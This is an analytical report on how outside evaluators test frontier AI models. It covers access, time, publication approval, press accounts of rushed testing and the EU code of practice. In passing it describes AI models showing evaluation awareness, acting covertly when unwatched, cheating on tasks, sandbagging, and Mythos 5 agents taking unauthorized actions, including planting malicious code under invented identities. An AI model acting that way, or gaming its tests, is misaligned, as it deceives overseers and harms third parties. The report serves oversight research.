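METR reports that OpenAI gave it access to the final checkpoint, the "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex scaffold and updated answers to a questionnaire from an earlier study of risks inside AI companies. The guide might have been useful in November 2025, when METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with the Codex scaffold was below an hour. OpenAI also shared benchmark scores and reports of incidents in which the model misbehaved inside the company.

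In the taxonomy's terms, METR had generous black-box access and an unusual amount of information. The incident reports let METR comment on OpenAI's monitoring, which it could not have learned about from the model alone. But METR saw only the incidents that OpenAI had detected and chosen to share, and nothing on its list would have let it search for others.

The evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied more heavily on developer assurances. METR listed five assumptions behind its risk assessment and summarized what OpenAI had told it about each. How much a wrong assurance would weaken the assessment depends on which one it was.

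- **Training gave the model no reason to mislead testers.** OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities or put direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. If it had, METR's reading of 81 transcripts would be worth much less.
- **The model was not much better than earlier ones at sandbagging or tampering.** OpenAI stated that its capabilities fitted the trend in training compute and that it knew of no particular reason to think the reasoning harder to monitor. If this was wrong, the comparison with earlier models would give false comfort.
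- **METR's results agreed with OpenAI's evidence.** OpenAI knew of nothing that directly contradicted them, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. An undisclosed technique would make METR's time horizon too low.
- **The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage OpenAI.** The company was not relying on it for critical safety or evaluation work, and it did not let the model perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. METR had no view of OpenAI's internal systems from which to confirm this.
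- **METR's forecast rested on reasonable assumptions.** Here METR reports only that OpenAI shared confidential information.

The forecast was METR's 20-hour upper bound for the following six months. Before OpenAI told it anything, METR chose to allow for the possibility that OpenAI already had a similarly capable model 60 days before the release. Its worst-case extrapolation came to 13 hours 25 minutes. METR then received confidential information that made it more confident in a bound of 20 hours. Readers can follow the extrapolation, but they have to trust METR that the confidential information supports the bound, and METR relied on OpenAI's word for that information.

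Several of the statements cover only what OpenAI knew. A company can honestly report "no known evidence" of a problem because nobody there has looked for it. The assurances are still useful because they commit a company to specific claims that a later leak, incident or investigation could show to be false.

When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, Anthropic provided existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read an unredacted version. In both cases METR was reviewing Anthropic's own reasoning, for which documents and interviews are more useful than new tests. An interviewer can ask follow-up questions, which is hard with a questionnaire when the first answers arrive six days into a two-week evaluation.

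### Uneven access to reasoning

Souly and colleagues at UK AISI tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 would sabotage AI safety research. They had the full chain of thought for the three Claude models but not for GPT-5. They found no sabotage by any of the four, but they could judge GPT-5 only by its actions and visible output, so they could not tell whether it had considered sabotage and decided against it.

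The missing reasoning also makes evaluation awareness harder to measure, because the team counted remarks about being tested in both the reasoning and the output. Sonnet 4.5 made such remarks in 36.3% of cases with reasoning on and 26.5% with it off. If testers can't read a model's reasoning, a low count might mean only that the remarks were in the hidden part.

In its account of outside testing, OpenAI says that it gave several organisations direct access to GPT-5's chain of thought, and METR had studied the model's reasoning for its own report. AISI's study doesn't explain why its access differed. The team may have used the released model through the ordinary interface. Readers can't assume that all of GPT-5's evaluators worked under the same conditions.

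### Data retention and rate limits

Evaluators also care whether the developer stores their prompts and the model's answers, which a zero-data-retention arrangement rules out. Without one, the developer could study the evaluator's private tasks, and if the tasks ended up in training data, they would be useless for testing later models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Anthropic says that external evaluations of its models use zero-data-retention settings, and OpenAI offers the same "where needed".

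METR could see GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning only if it accepted data storage, because the endpoints that showed the reasoning did not have zero data retention. None of the 81 transcripts it examined came from HCAST, its larger task collection. METR gives no reason. It may have wanted to keep those tasks off OpenAI's servers, or it may have had too little time after the bug notice.

Storing logs also has a legitimate use, because if an evaluator's account is stolen, the developer's logs may be the only record of what the thief did with an unreleased model. Evaluators' wish for privacy therefore conflicts with the audit trails that Charnock and colleagues recommend as a safeguard. Logging who connected and when, but not the content, would partly meet both needs.

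Reports seldom mention rate limits, although a tenfold difference in speed determined whether the illustrative test suite described earlier took half a day or most of a week. METR's access log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has no entry for rate limits. OpenAI said Apollo had "high-throughput" access to GPT-6 Astra, which is more than most reports disclose, but it didn't give a number.

### Who approves publication

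METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max opens with the same note on independence as its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. A footnote describes an informal understanding that the staff would check for confidential material and intellectual property, not approve the conclusions about safety.

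In the same footnote, METR warns against relying too much on this understanding because OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR could freely publish only the parts that relied on information that had since become public, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It still thinks company review of such reports is reasonable, since developers won't share technical details if an evaluator might publish them by accident.

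OpenAI describes the purpose of its review a little differently, saying that it reviews and approves publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Accuracy is a broader ground than confidentiality, because a company that disagrees with a finding can call it inaccurate. METR's informal understanding protects METR only as long as OpenAI's reviewers share that understanding.

OpenAI has published what it calls illustrative excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. One treats the outputs of non-public models as confidential, along with any work an evaluator produces by using them, and requires written approval before publication. The definition of a non-public model includes unreleased "versions and snapshots". Another excerpt exempts results from the version OpenAI has made generally available, and lets most confidentiality duties lapse after two years, except for trade secrets.

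Under clauses like these, an evaluator who tested the released version can publish its results more freely after the launch, while one who tested only an earlier snapshot still needs OpenAI's approval. Results from the earlier snapshot are also less relevant to the model the public is using. OpenAI doesn't say which evaluators agreed to which wording.

In an online discussion that appears to concern METR's GPT-5 report, Lucas Sato, who works at METR, says a review removed details and specific wording from the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report METR had sent OpenAI on 1 August. He says none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone. The longer extracts are probably the greatest loss to outside researchers, who might have interpreted the reasoning differently.

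METR (2026) published both its original and updated reviews of Anthropic's argument about automated research in the company's February 2026 risk report. It directs readers to the original, which covers the report as METR first received it. Publishing both versions lets readers see whether METR's assessment changed, which they could not tell from a single final document written after rounds of discussion with the developer.

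### What silence can mean

METR's secrecy rules go further than the contract excerpts. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), staff refer to each non-public model by an animal codename and normally avoid naming its developer, even among colleagues who know it. Only the researchers on an evaluation can see the model's outputs. The policy warns staff against confirming that METR lacks access to a model, because people could then take a later refusal to comment on another model as confirmation that METR has access to it. Staff may use only public information when commenting on AI companies.

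The rules are sensible, but they make METR's silence about a new model almost uninformative. The developer may have refused access, METR may have been too busy, or the work may still be under way. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists xAI among the companies that have provided METR with access and tokens, but none of the fifteen model evaluations it lists covers an xAI model. The access may have been for METR's research or engineering, which the page also mentions. Readers of METR's publications could not distinguish a refusal like the one the press reported for UK AISI and Claude Mythos 5.1 from a full schedule or unfinished work.

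A gap in a published report is almost as hard to interpret. METR's list of the access it had to GPT-5.6 Sol does not include log-probabilities, perhaps because METR did not ask for them. If METR did ask and OpenAI refused, a contract that makes its own terms confidential, as one of OpenAI's excerpts does, could prevent METR from saying so. Evaluators could add a line listing the access they requested but did not receive. The developer would have to agree to it, and evaluators could insist on this more easily before the work starts.

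Missing conclusions are the most serious case. Developers have allowed the publication of unflattering findings, including Sol's record rate of cheating and Apollo's advice against deploying an early Claude Opus 4. This is decent evidence that they don't routinely suppress bad news, but it can't show how often they do, because a blocked conclusion would leave no trace in the published record. METR's statement that the review changed nothing is therefore valuable, especially if METR repeats it every time, because readers would notice if it disappeared. However, OpenAI approved the post containing that statement, which is a reason to read it with some caution.

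### Apollo's case for looking inside the model

Apollo Research argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing organisation AVERI, that black-box testing is losing its value for assessing the risk that models deceive the people who oversee them. The argument starts from evaluation awareness, since a deceptive model that recognizes a test can behave well until the test is over. Reading the chain of thought helps only when the model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested.

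In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited o3's reasoning. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. The remarks therefore influenced what the model did, which an evaluator could not have shown without being able to edit the reasoning.

The other evidence comes from Anthropic, whose researchers used the activations of Claude Mythos Preview to look for suspicion that the model did not express. They found unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in 0.8%. When they suppressed the internal signals associated with awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some forms of misbehaviour increased.

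Apollo wants outside evaluators to have access to at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, the relevant tools and intermediate activations. If a company reduces a model's awareness during its own tests, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. Their access should be equivalent to that of the company's own testers, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it.

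The request for equal access is the strongest part of Apollo's case. If a company has to alter a model's internal state to trust its own test results, it can hardly expect outsiders to get reliable results without doing the same. Apollo's broader claim, that evaluators must assume test awareness is always present and always affects the results, goes beyond the figures it cites. Evaluators can also misread activations. A signal that seems to mean "this is a test" might respond to anything that resembles an exam question, and suppressing it might change the model in other ways. Apollo's business is this kind of evaluation, so it would also benefit from the access it recommends.

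The main alternative is to make tests more realistic. In AISI's study, Souly and colleagues ran ordinary coding tasks through their copy of Claude Code, and models could barely distinguish the results from real use. The best model chose correctly 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But the models still rated the sabotage scenarios as more test-like than real use. Some of that difference may be unavoidable, since a model that has never had a high-stakes job has good reason to treat its first one as a possible test. Realism helps least in the cases that worry Apollo most, which is a good reason to want access to activations as well.

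### Why developers hold back

Developers' first worry about giving evaluators more access is theft. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator can use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, and might use activations and gradients to recover some of its parameters. If details of how a tester bypassed the safeguards leaked, they would help an attacker, and a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model for a cyberattack. Because the same few organisations test several companies' models, they might also accidentally reveal one company's methods to another.

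Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026 and spent a substantial amount of its credits. The key worked only for public models; the theft of a key to an unreleased helpful-only model would have been more serious. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR considers both incidents near-misses with limited consequences.

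OpenAI announced a review of its approach to third-party testing after models reached the public internet from a misconfigured outside test environment. Tighter rules after such incidents would be understandable, but they could leave outside testers with less access as models become more dangerous.

Limited staff time is another reason companies withhold access. Employees have to negotiate terms, set up accounts, answer questions and read drafts, often in the weeks before a launch. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says that repeating a company's tests in full also takes substantial time and computing power. It advises developers to provide only the minimum information necessary and to require evaluators to show they can protect sensitive material before receiving it.

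Apollo could accept the words "minimum necessary", since it argues that activations are necessary for its work, but it disagrees with the Forum about who has to prove what is necessary. Under the Forum's approach, the developer decides what an evaluator needs, while Apollo would have the developer justify each refusal. *Evaluation Awareness*, an IAPS policy paper, judges that Apollo, METR and CAISI "currently lack the time and model access needed" for rigorous testing, which suggests that leaving the decision to developers has not worked well so far.

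Most of the proposed safeguards already exist in other industries. Companies can give auditors accounts that expire automatically, limit each person to the material they need, record every connection and keep the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Evaluators can run some white-box tools through an interface while the model's parameters stay on the developer's servers. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) proposes that national authorities certify evaluators so that each company would not have to vet them separately.

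*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* contains a more technical plan, which combines hardware that protects data during processing, a standard interface that exposes useful signals without the raw parameters, and a controlled exit that limits how much information can leave. Charnock and colleagues are more cautious about how soon such tools will be ready. They note that secure enclaves, a form of protected hardware, still require all parties to be online at once, and that privacy-preserving tools need to become more efficient for very large computations. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" today, because ordinary interfaces and legal agreements can handle most of its risks.

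Deeper access also takes longer to use. A team that receives activations for the first time has to build and check its probes before it can learn anything from them, and if a secure room takes a week to arrange, half of a two-week window is gone. Companies and evaluators could avoid most of this delay by setting up the connection once, on a model that is already public, and keeping it ready for the next release.

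## Press accounts of shortened or refused testing, and the replies

Evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements can seldom publish complaints about their testing time, so these complaints usually reach the public through journalists citing anonymous sources. Four such accounts appeared between 2024 and 2026. Readers can partly check the earlier ones against published testing durations.

### GPT-4o's single week

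OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Later that year, the Washington Post reported that testers had compressed the model's tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. The story, which the Sun Journal reprinted, relied on three people familiar with the matter, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. One complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new preparedness policy, which covers harms such as mass deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

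A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed that the tests took place in a single week. He thought a week was enough to complete them but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking its whole approach. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that the company "didn't cut corners" and had committed to allowing more time in future.

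The representative also described how the team had prepared. In April, when he realized that time would be tight, he agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held practice runs in the weeks before the launch and scheduled human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal board that reviews the results, that the board would have little time to analyse them.

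Because of this preparation, staff didn't have to spend the week on setup, so the testing seems less rushed than its length suggests. The fallback plan was probably the most valuable part, because it meant a bad result need not delay the launch. But the plan worked only if somebody recognized a bad result in time, and the advisers responsible for judging the results had the least time to do so.

The published record is compatible with the Post's story. The single week it reported was for the formal preparedness tests, and OpenAI's red-teamers had already been working on GPT-4o for weeks. METR and Apollo Research started after the launch, so their work could not have made up for a hurried week before it. Held told the Post that the company had carried out "extensive internal and external" tests. If she was counting METR's and Apollo's work, some of that testing came too late to affect the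 launch.

The Post's story, together with OpenAI's reply, is good evidence that the formal tests took a week and that employees objected. It doesn't show that testing for only a week missed a danger, and the employees who objected expected the model to pass. Two former employees whom the Post quotes by name provide weaker evidence about these tests. William Saunders, who described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work, had resigned in February, before the tests took place. Jan Leike resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but he was describing the company's priorities and gave no figure for any test.

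### The Financial Times on OpenAI, April 2025

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes this to eight people familiar with the matter. TechBriefly describes the eight as OpenAI staff or third-party testers and says the same work had previously taken several months. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. The word "reckless" comes from a current tester whom City AM doesn't name.

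The newspaper's sources also complained about the kind of testing. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had promised specialized tests for misuse such as building biological weapons. These tests need custom data, fine-tuning and outside experts. OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models, so nobody could tell how o1 or o3-mini would perform in the same tests. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints that the company then kept developing.

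In reply, OpenAI attributed the faster testing to automation, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard requires fine-tuning, and that it follows best practices and documents them openly. It said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

The reply about automation is more a defense of shorter testing than a denial of it. It is only partly convincing, because automation speeds up running the tasks much more than it speeds up elicitation or reading transcripts. In its reply about fine-tuning, OpenAI didn't dispute that the newer models had gone without it. The lack of a standard explains why OpenAI was free to skip fine-tuning, but it doesn't show whether a fine-tuned o3-mini would have been dangerous.

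Outsiders cannot check the claim that two versions are "nearly identical" without access to both. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* lists a near-final checkpoint among the versions tested, so the company did disclose that it tested a version other than the final one. The card also warns that performance in production may vary with system updates, the final parameters and the system prompt. This caveat is honest, but it doesn't include the size of the difference.

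The contrast between six months and a few days is weaker than it looks because the two figures appear to measure different things. Six months is a plausible length for the whole GPT-4 campaign, given when OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, while the "days" in 2025 appear to describe the time individual testers had. Some GPT-4 testers may also have had only a short time with the model. The long campaign did not mean long testing of the released model, since the only date OpenAI gave for testing GPT-4's launch version was four days before release.

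### Checking the "days" against o3

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025, five days after the story appeared. In their accounts of the story, The Decoder writes that testers had "just days" to evaluate o3, while Investing.com applies the claim to OpenAI's recent models in general.

The stated durations don't support the narrower version in METR's case. OpenAI said METR had 15 days and METR said three weeks, a figure The Decoder itself repeated in a later article. If METR tested for three weeks, up to the eve of the launch, it began on about 26 March, about two weeks before the Financial Times published its story.

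That doesn't refute the eight people's account, because no retelling identifies any of them as METR staff. Another outside group may have received o3 much later than METR did. OpenAI's own staff may have had weeks with earlier checkpoints and only days with the launch candidate. No public document gives the staff's testing time.

The claim fits OpenAI's previous releases better. METR had about a week with each of o1-preview and GPT-4.5, and people speaking to a journalist in early April could easily have had those launches in mind. But METR's published access times don't show a fall from months to days either, and they were rising by that spring.

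After o3's release, TechCrunch reported on METR's evaluation under a headline about how little time METR had had. The story relies on a caveat METR published with its results, which said that it did the work in a relatively short time. This is better evidence than an anonymous remark because it comes from a named organisation and readers can look it up. But METR described how long the evaluation took, and TechCrunch went further, writing that METR "suggests that it wasn't given much time". METR didn't mention a request for more days or a refusal in the caveat. The evaluation may have been short because METR's staff were busy with other work or because the launch date moved.

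The Financial Times report and OpenAI's answers make it likely that testing had sped up and that several people involved thought it had become too fast. It is unknown how much testing time fell, for which models and for how many testers. No one quoted in retellings of the report identifies a danger that the faster tests missed.

### Days instead of weeks, July 2026

In July 2026, shortly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting far less time before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. It also said that researchers often share a single rate-limited endpoint (a connection to the model with capped use) with other testers, so they soon reach the cap and can't run large evaluations in the time they have.

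This account is the hardest of the four to check. Axios doesn't name or count these testers or identify the companies and models involved, and the article includes no reply from a developer about testing time. It also doesn't date the earlier period when testers had weeks to test.

The published durations give limited support to the claim that testing time fell from weeks to days. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models and METR's time with OpenAI's had both shortened in the previous year, but neither had fallen that far. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released about six weeks after the article. That fits the claim's "days", but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card gives no duration for Apollo's work, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

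The shared endpoint may matter more than the number of days. The illustrative test suite described earlier takes 4.75 days at a million tokens a minute. If three evaluators share that limit equally and run suites of the same size, each needs 14.25 days. A system card could truthfully report two weeks of access for each evaluator, although each could do no more testing in that time than it could in five days with the full limit to itself. The evaluators are also likely to need the model at the same time, because they are working towards the same launch. Reports seldom give rate limits, so it is unclear how common sharing is.

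Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies let outsiders test unreleased models voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". He attributes short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks to that dependence. His argument would explain why current testers did not speak by name, which is easier for Chan now that he has left METR.

It explains well why evaluators don't push harder for time, but it probably only partly explains why time is short. If the law required developers to admit evaluators, a developer racing a competitor to launch would still be in a hurry and might still have little computing capacity to spare for an unreleased model.

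Chan's explanation fits the cost of benchmarks least well. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. To do this responsibly, he said, his team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. A legal right to test models would not lower that price, though a developer could choose to pay it. When Canal raised the problem with one frontier company, it suggested letting its model look for new vulnerabilities on the open internet, which would be risky for whoever runs the software.

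Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, thinks outside testing should happen during training. Axios quotes his argument that release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could already do harm during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face attack supports his argument, since it happened during an evaluation. On this view, even a long testing period just before launch comes too late. The argument is weaker for public misuse, most of which can't happen until release, so the length of that final period still matters for tests of biological or cyberattack risks.

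### Claude Mythos 5.1 and the British institute

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the company had not let UK AISI test the model before release but had given access to comparable American organisations. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* names the reporters as Lucy Fisher and Madhumita Murgia and notes that TNW had not independently verified the story.

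The sources were people in or close to the British government. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language retelling, quotes one government source who was certain that AISI had not tested the model and said national security officials feared the start of a pattern. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a British fear that only Washington would get to review frontier AI.

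The British government did not deny the report. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*) that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. Anthropic declined to comment to the Financial Times and had not answered ITPro by publication. Anthropic's closest public statement, that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access for partners at home and abroad, does not mention AISI.

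According to ITPro, Anthropic had never previously excluded AISI from its pre-release testing. TNW cites a broader claim from the Financial Times that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch. That claim is harder to verify because companies have no general duty to disclose skipped tests.

#### Three possible reasons

British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but they had no confirmation at the time. Later in September, a Bloomberg story republished by Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* made this more likely. It reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until US authorities had reviewed them. Politico reported this first, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. OpenAI declined to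 comment, and neither Anthropic nor the White House replied immediately. Bloomberg also reported that Anthropic had given AISI no explanation.

LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states as fact that the US request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. That is plausible, but the Bloomberg story doesn't date the request. If it was already in force in August, AISI could have tested Astra only if US reviewers had cleared the model first or OpenAI had ignored the request. If the request came later, it cannot explain what happened to Mythos 5.1.

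Another possible reason is that only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. In June, the US government had also temporarily barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models. But Ticong points out that AISI tested Mythos 5 despite similar restrictions.

Problems during AISI's earlier tests could also have played a part. Ticong reports that AISI recorded 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and that 17 of the actions involved Mythos 5. In one case an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the cyber safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour, and paused some external cyber evaluations. The company may have been reluctant to repeat such tests so soon, although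 this would not explain why American testers still had access.

#### What AISI missed, and the reversal

In Anthropic's newer assessment, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the simulation does not predict behaviour in real use. AISI had seen Mythos 5 misbehave in its own tests, so it was unusually well placed to check the improvement. The public could use Claude Fable 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.1, but it blocks much of the sensitive biology and cybersecurity work that AISI would have wanted to examine. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, received only Mythos 5.

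In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations, and had changed its defences in response to their findings. AISI can still find problems in Mythos 5.1 after the release, but Anthropic can no longer fix them before customers start using the model.

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays a Telegraph report of 11 October that the US administration had withdrawn its request. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the country would keep its access to the most powerful models before release. *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg account published by NDTV Profit, reports that he was confident AISI would be able to test the latest generation. Asked how durable the arrangement was,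 he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

News reports differ on what the United States reversed. The Straits Times calls it a request, NDTV Profit a policy that required White House approval, and LBC a ban. The difference affects how much of the decision was Anthropic's, since a company can turn down a request. Narayan's reported remarks do not establish whether AISI has since received Mythos 5.1. The reversal also gives AISI no right to see the next model, so Anthropic or OpenAI could still decline to share it.

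## Standards for minimum testing time and its disclosure

The clearest figure for how long testing should take is 20 business days, from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Most other standards focus on what a report should contain. Some companies have begun to give evaluators access that continues after a single test.

### What the European code requires

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, one of the code's three chapters, covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones on the European market. Independent experts drafted it over nine months, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The lead drafters assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the code is a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. Companies that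 don't sign it must still meet the Act's requirements another way. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed.

Appendix 3.4 lists what a signatory must give the teams that evaluate its models: access to the model, information about it, computing power, staff, engineering support and time. The time has to be enough "to competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" the tests, given the risk, the method and how new the method is. The appendix gives 20 business days only as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. A signatory must therefore provide adequate time, which may be more or less than 20 business days, although a company that gave much less for an ordinary test would need to explain why.

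Appendix 3.4 applies to the company's own staff, as shown by Measure 7.3 of the chapter, which refers to "internal model evaluation teams (pursuant to Appendix 3.4)". Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to give independent external evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources on the basis of Appendix 3.4. A company therefore can't satisfy the code by giving outsiders four weeks to test but its own staff only a weekend.

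The 20-day benchmark covers designing and analysing the tests as well as running them, so an evaluator can meet it with fewer than 20 days of access to the model. For example, it could spend eight business days preparing before it receives the model, ten working with the model and two on analysis, with an access window of only ten or twelve days. The access levels described earlier, AL1 to AL3, seem to treat the 20 days as access time, which is stricter than the Commission's wording.

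The chapter also doesn't require evaluators to spend all of that time on the version the company releases. Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, but they needn't repeat earlier parts that are "still appropriate". Weeks of testing on an early checkpoint can count if later training hasn't made the results out of date, which the company is the first to judge. After release, a deliberate change that undermines the company's case for the model's safety requires a new assessment before the changed version reaches the market.

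Appendix 3.4 includes access to activations, gradients, log-probabilities, the chain of thought and a helpful-only version of the model. It qualifies all of these with "as appropriate", so a signatory can withhold any of them if it has a defensible reason.

### When a company can skip outside testing

The code lets a signatory go without outside evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the chapter appeared, or have gone through the full risk assessment itself. The new model has to pass three tests:

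- the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question;
- its scores on lightweight benchmarks, both of general ability and of the particular risk, are no higher than the reference model's, apart from minor gains that add no material risk;
- the company knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

Companies apply these tests to each risk separately, so a model might be exempt for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. For example, Anthropic's view that Claude Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 might support an exemption for some risks, if Fable 5 qualified as a reference model. But Opus 5's record result on one of UK AISI's simulated networks would make an exemption for cyberattacks harder to defend.

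A signatory is also excused if it can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A company that ran the call before the tests would need eight weeks for both, so it would have to start looking well before the model is finished.

Both exemptions concern outside evaluators only. The company's staff still have to test the model.

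### Who learns how long the testing took

Signatories must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must describe "the access and other resources" that internal teams and outside evaluators received. The measure doesn't mention time, but time most naturally counts as one of these resources, because Appendix 3.4 lists it with computing power and staff under a heading that refers to "adequate resources", and Appendix 3.5 uses the phrase "time, and other resources". A company could still write "several weeks" without obviously breaking the rule. Alternatively, the company can have its outside evaluators send the information directly to the AI Office.

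The AI Office normally has access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. If it believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may send an interim version first and deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. The interim version must justify the release but need not describe the testers' resources. The AI Office may therefore not learn how much time the testers had until three weeks after the model's release.

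Signatories do not have to publish testing time. They must publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and it must include high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards. A company's justification for treating a model as "similarly safe" also goes into the report to the AI Office, and such a model needs no public summary. Someone who reads about a three-day test in a system card therefore cannot tell whether the company claimed an exemption.

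Much therefore depends on how closely the AI Office reads what it receives. When the Commission published the code, the lead drafters urged it to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people and said its staff constantly faced urgent deadlines.

Evaluators have firmer rights after a release than before it. Once a model is on the market, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable public version, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. Signatories can't block or delay publication for more than 30 business days, except where a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, and they can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. The chapter doesn't limit publication delays for tests done before release. Signatories must attach or link to any report by their outside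 evaluators, as far as confidentiality permits, but an agreement like METR's, which requires the company's approval to publish, can continue.

### Guidance without legal force

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own association, says companies may bring in outside assessors at the times, and to the depth, most likely to produce useful signals. This flexibility is sensible to a point, because a test in the middle of training can be more useful than one in the last week. But the company decides what would be useful, and it also wants to launch. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research warned in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* that "If there are no hard constraints, then it is easy to do motivated reasoning". He said a company in a race will persuade itself that it needs to cut testing a little short.

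OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends that evaluators state whether a test measures the most a model can do, compares models under equal conditions or checks safeguards. It also recommends that they describe the system they tested, the run's budget, the elicitation and the checks on the result's validity. It says evaluators should check every assessment for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance.

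OpenAI gives examples of why testing time matters. UK AISI found that raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its performance on simulated networks by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the top budget. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe such a score as a lower bound. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 6 hours after human review for cheating.

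Evaluators need time to follow this advice, but OpenAI doesn't recommend a minimum testing period or ask reports to give the dates of access. The budget includes "wall-clock time", but that measures how long the model ran and doesn't show how long evaluators had to read the transcripts. OpenAI saves evaluators some time by sharing its advice on elicitation, and it asks them to run at least a baseline test with its Codex scaffold. The playbook isn't binding, even on OpenAI, though the company hopes it will influence national and international standards.

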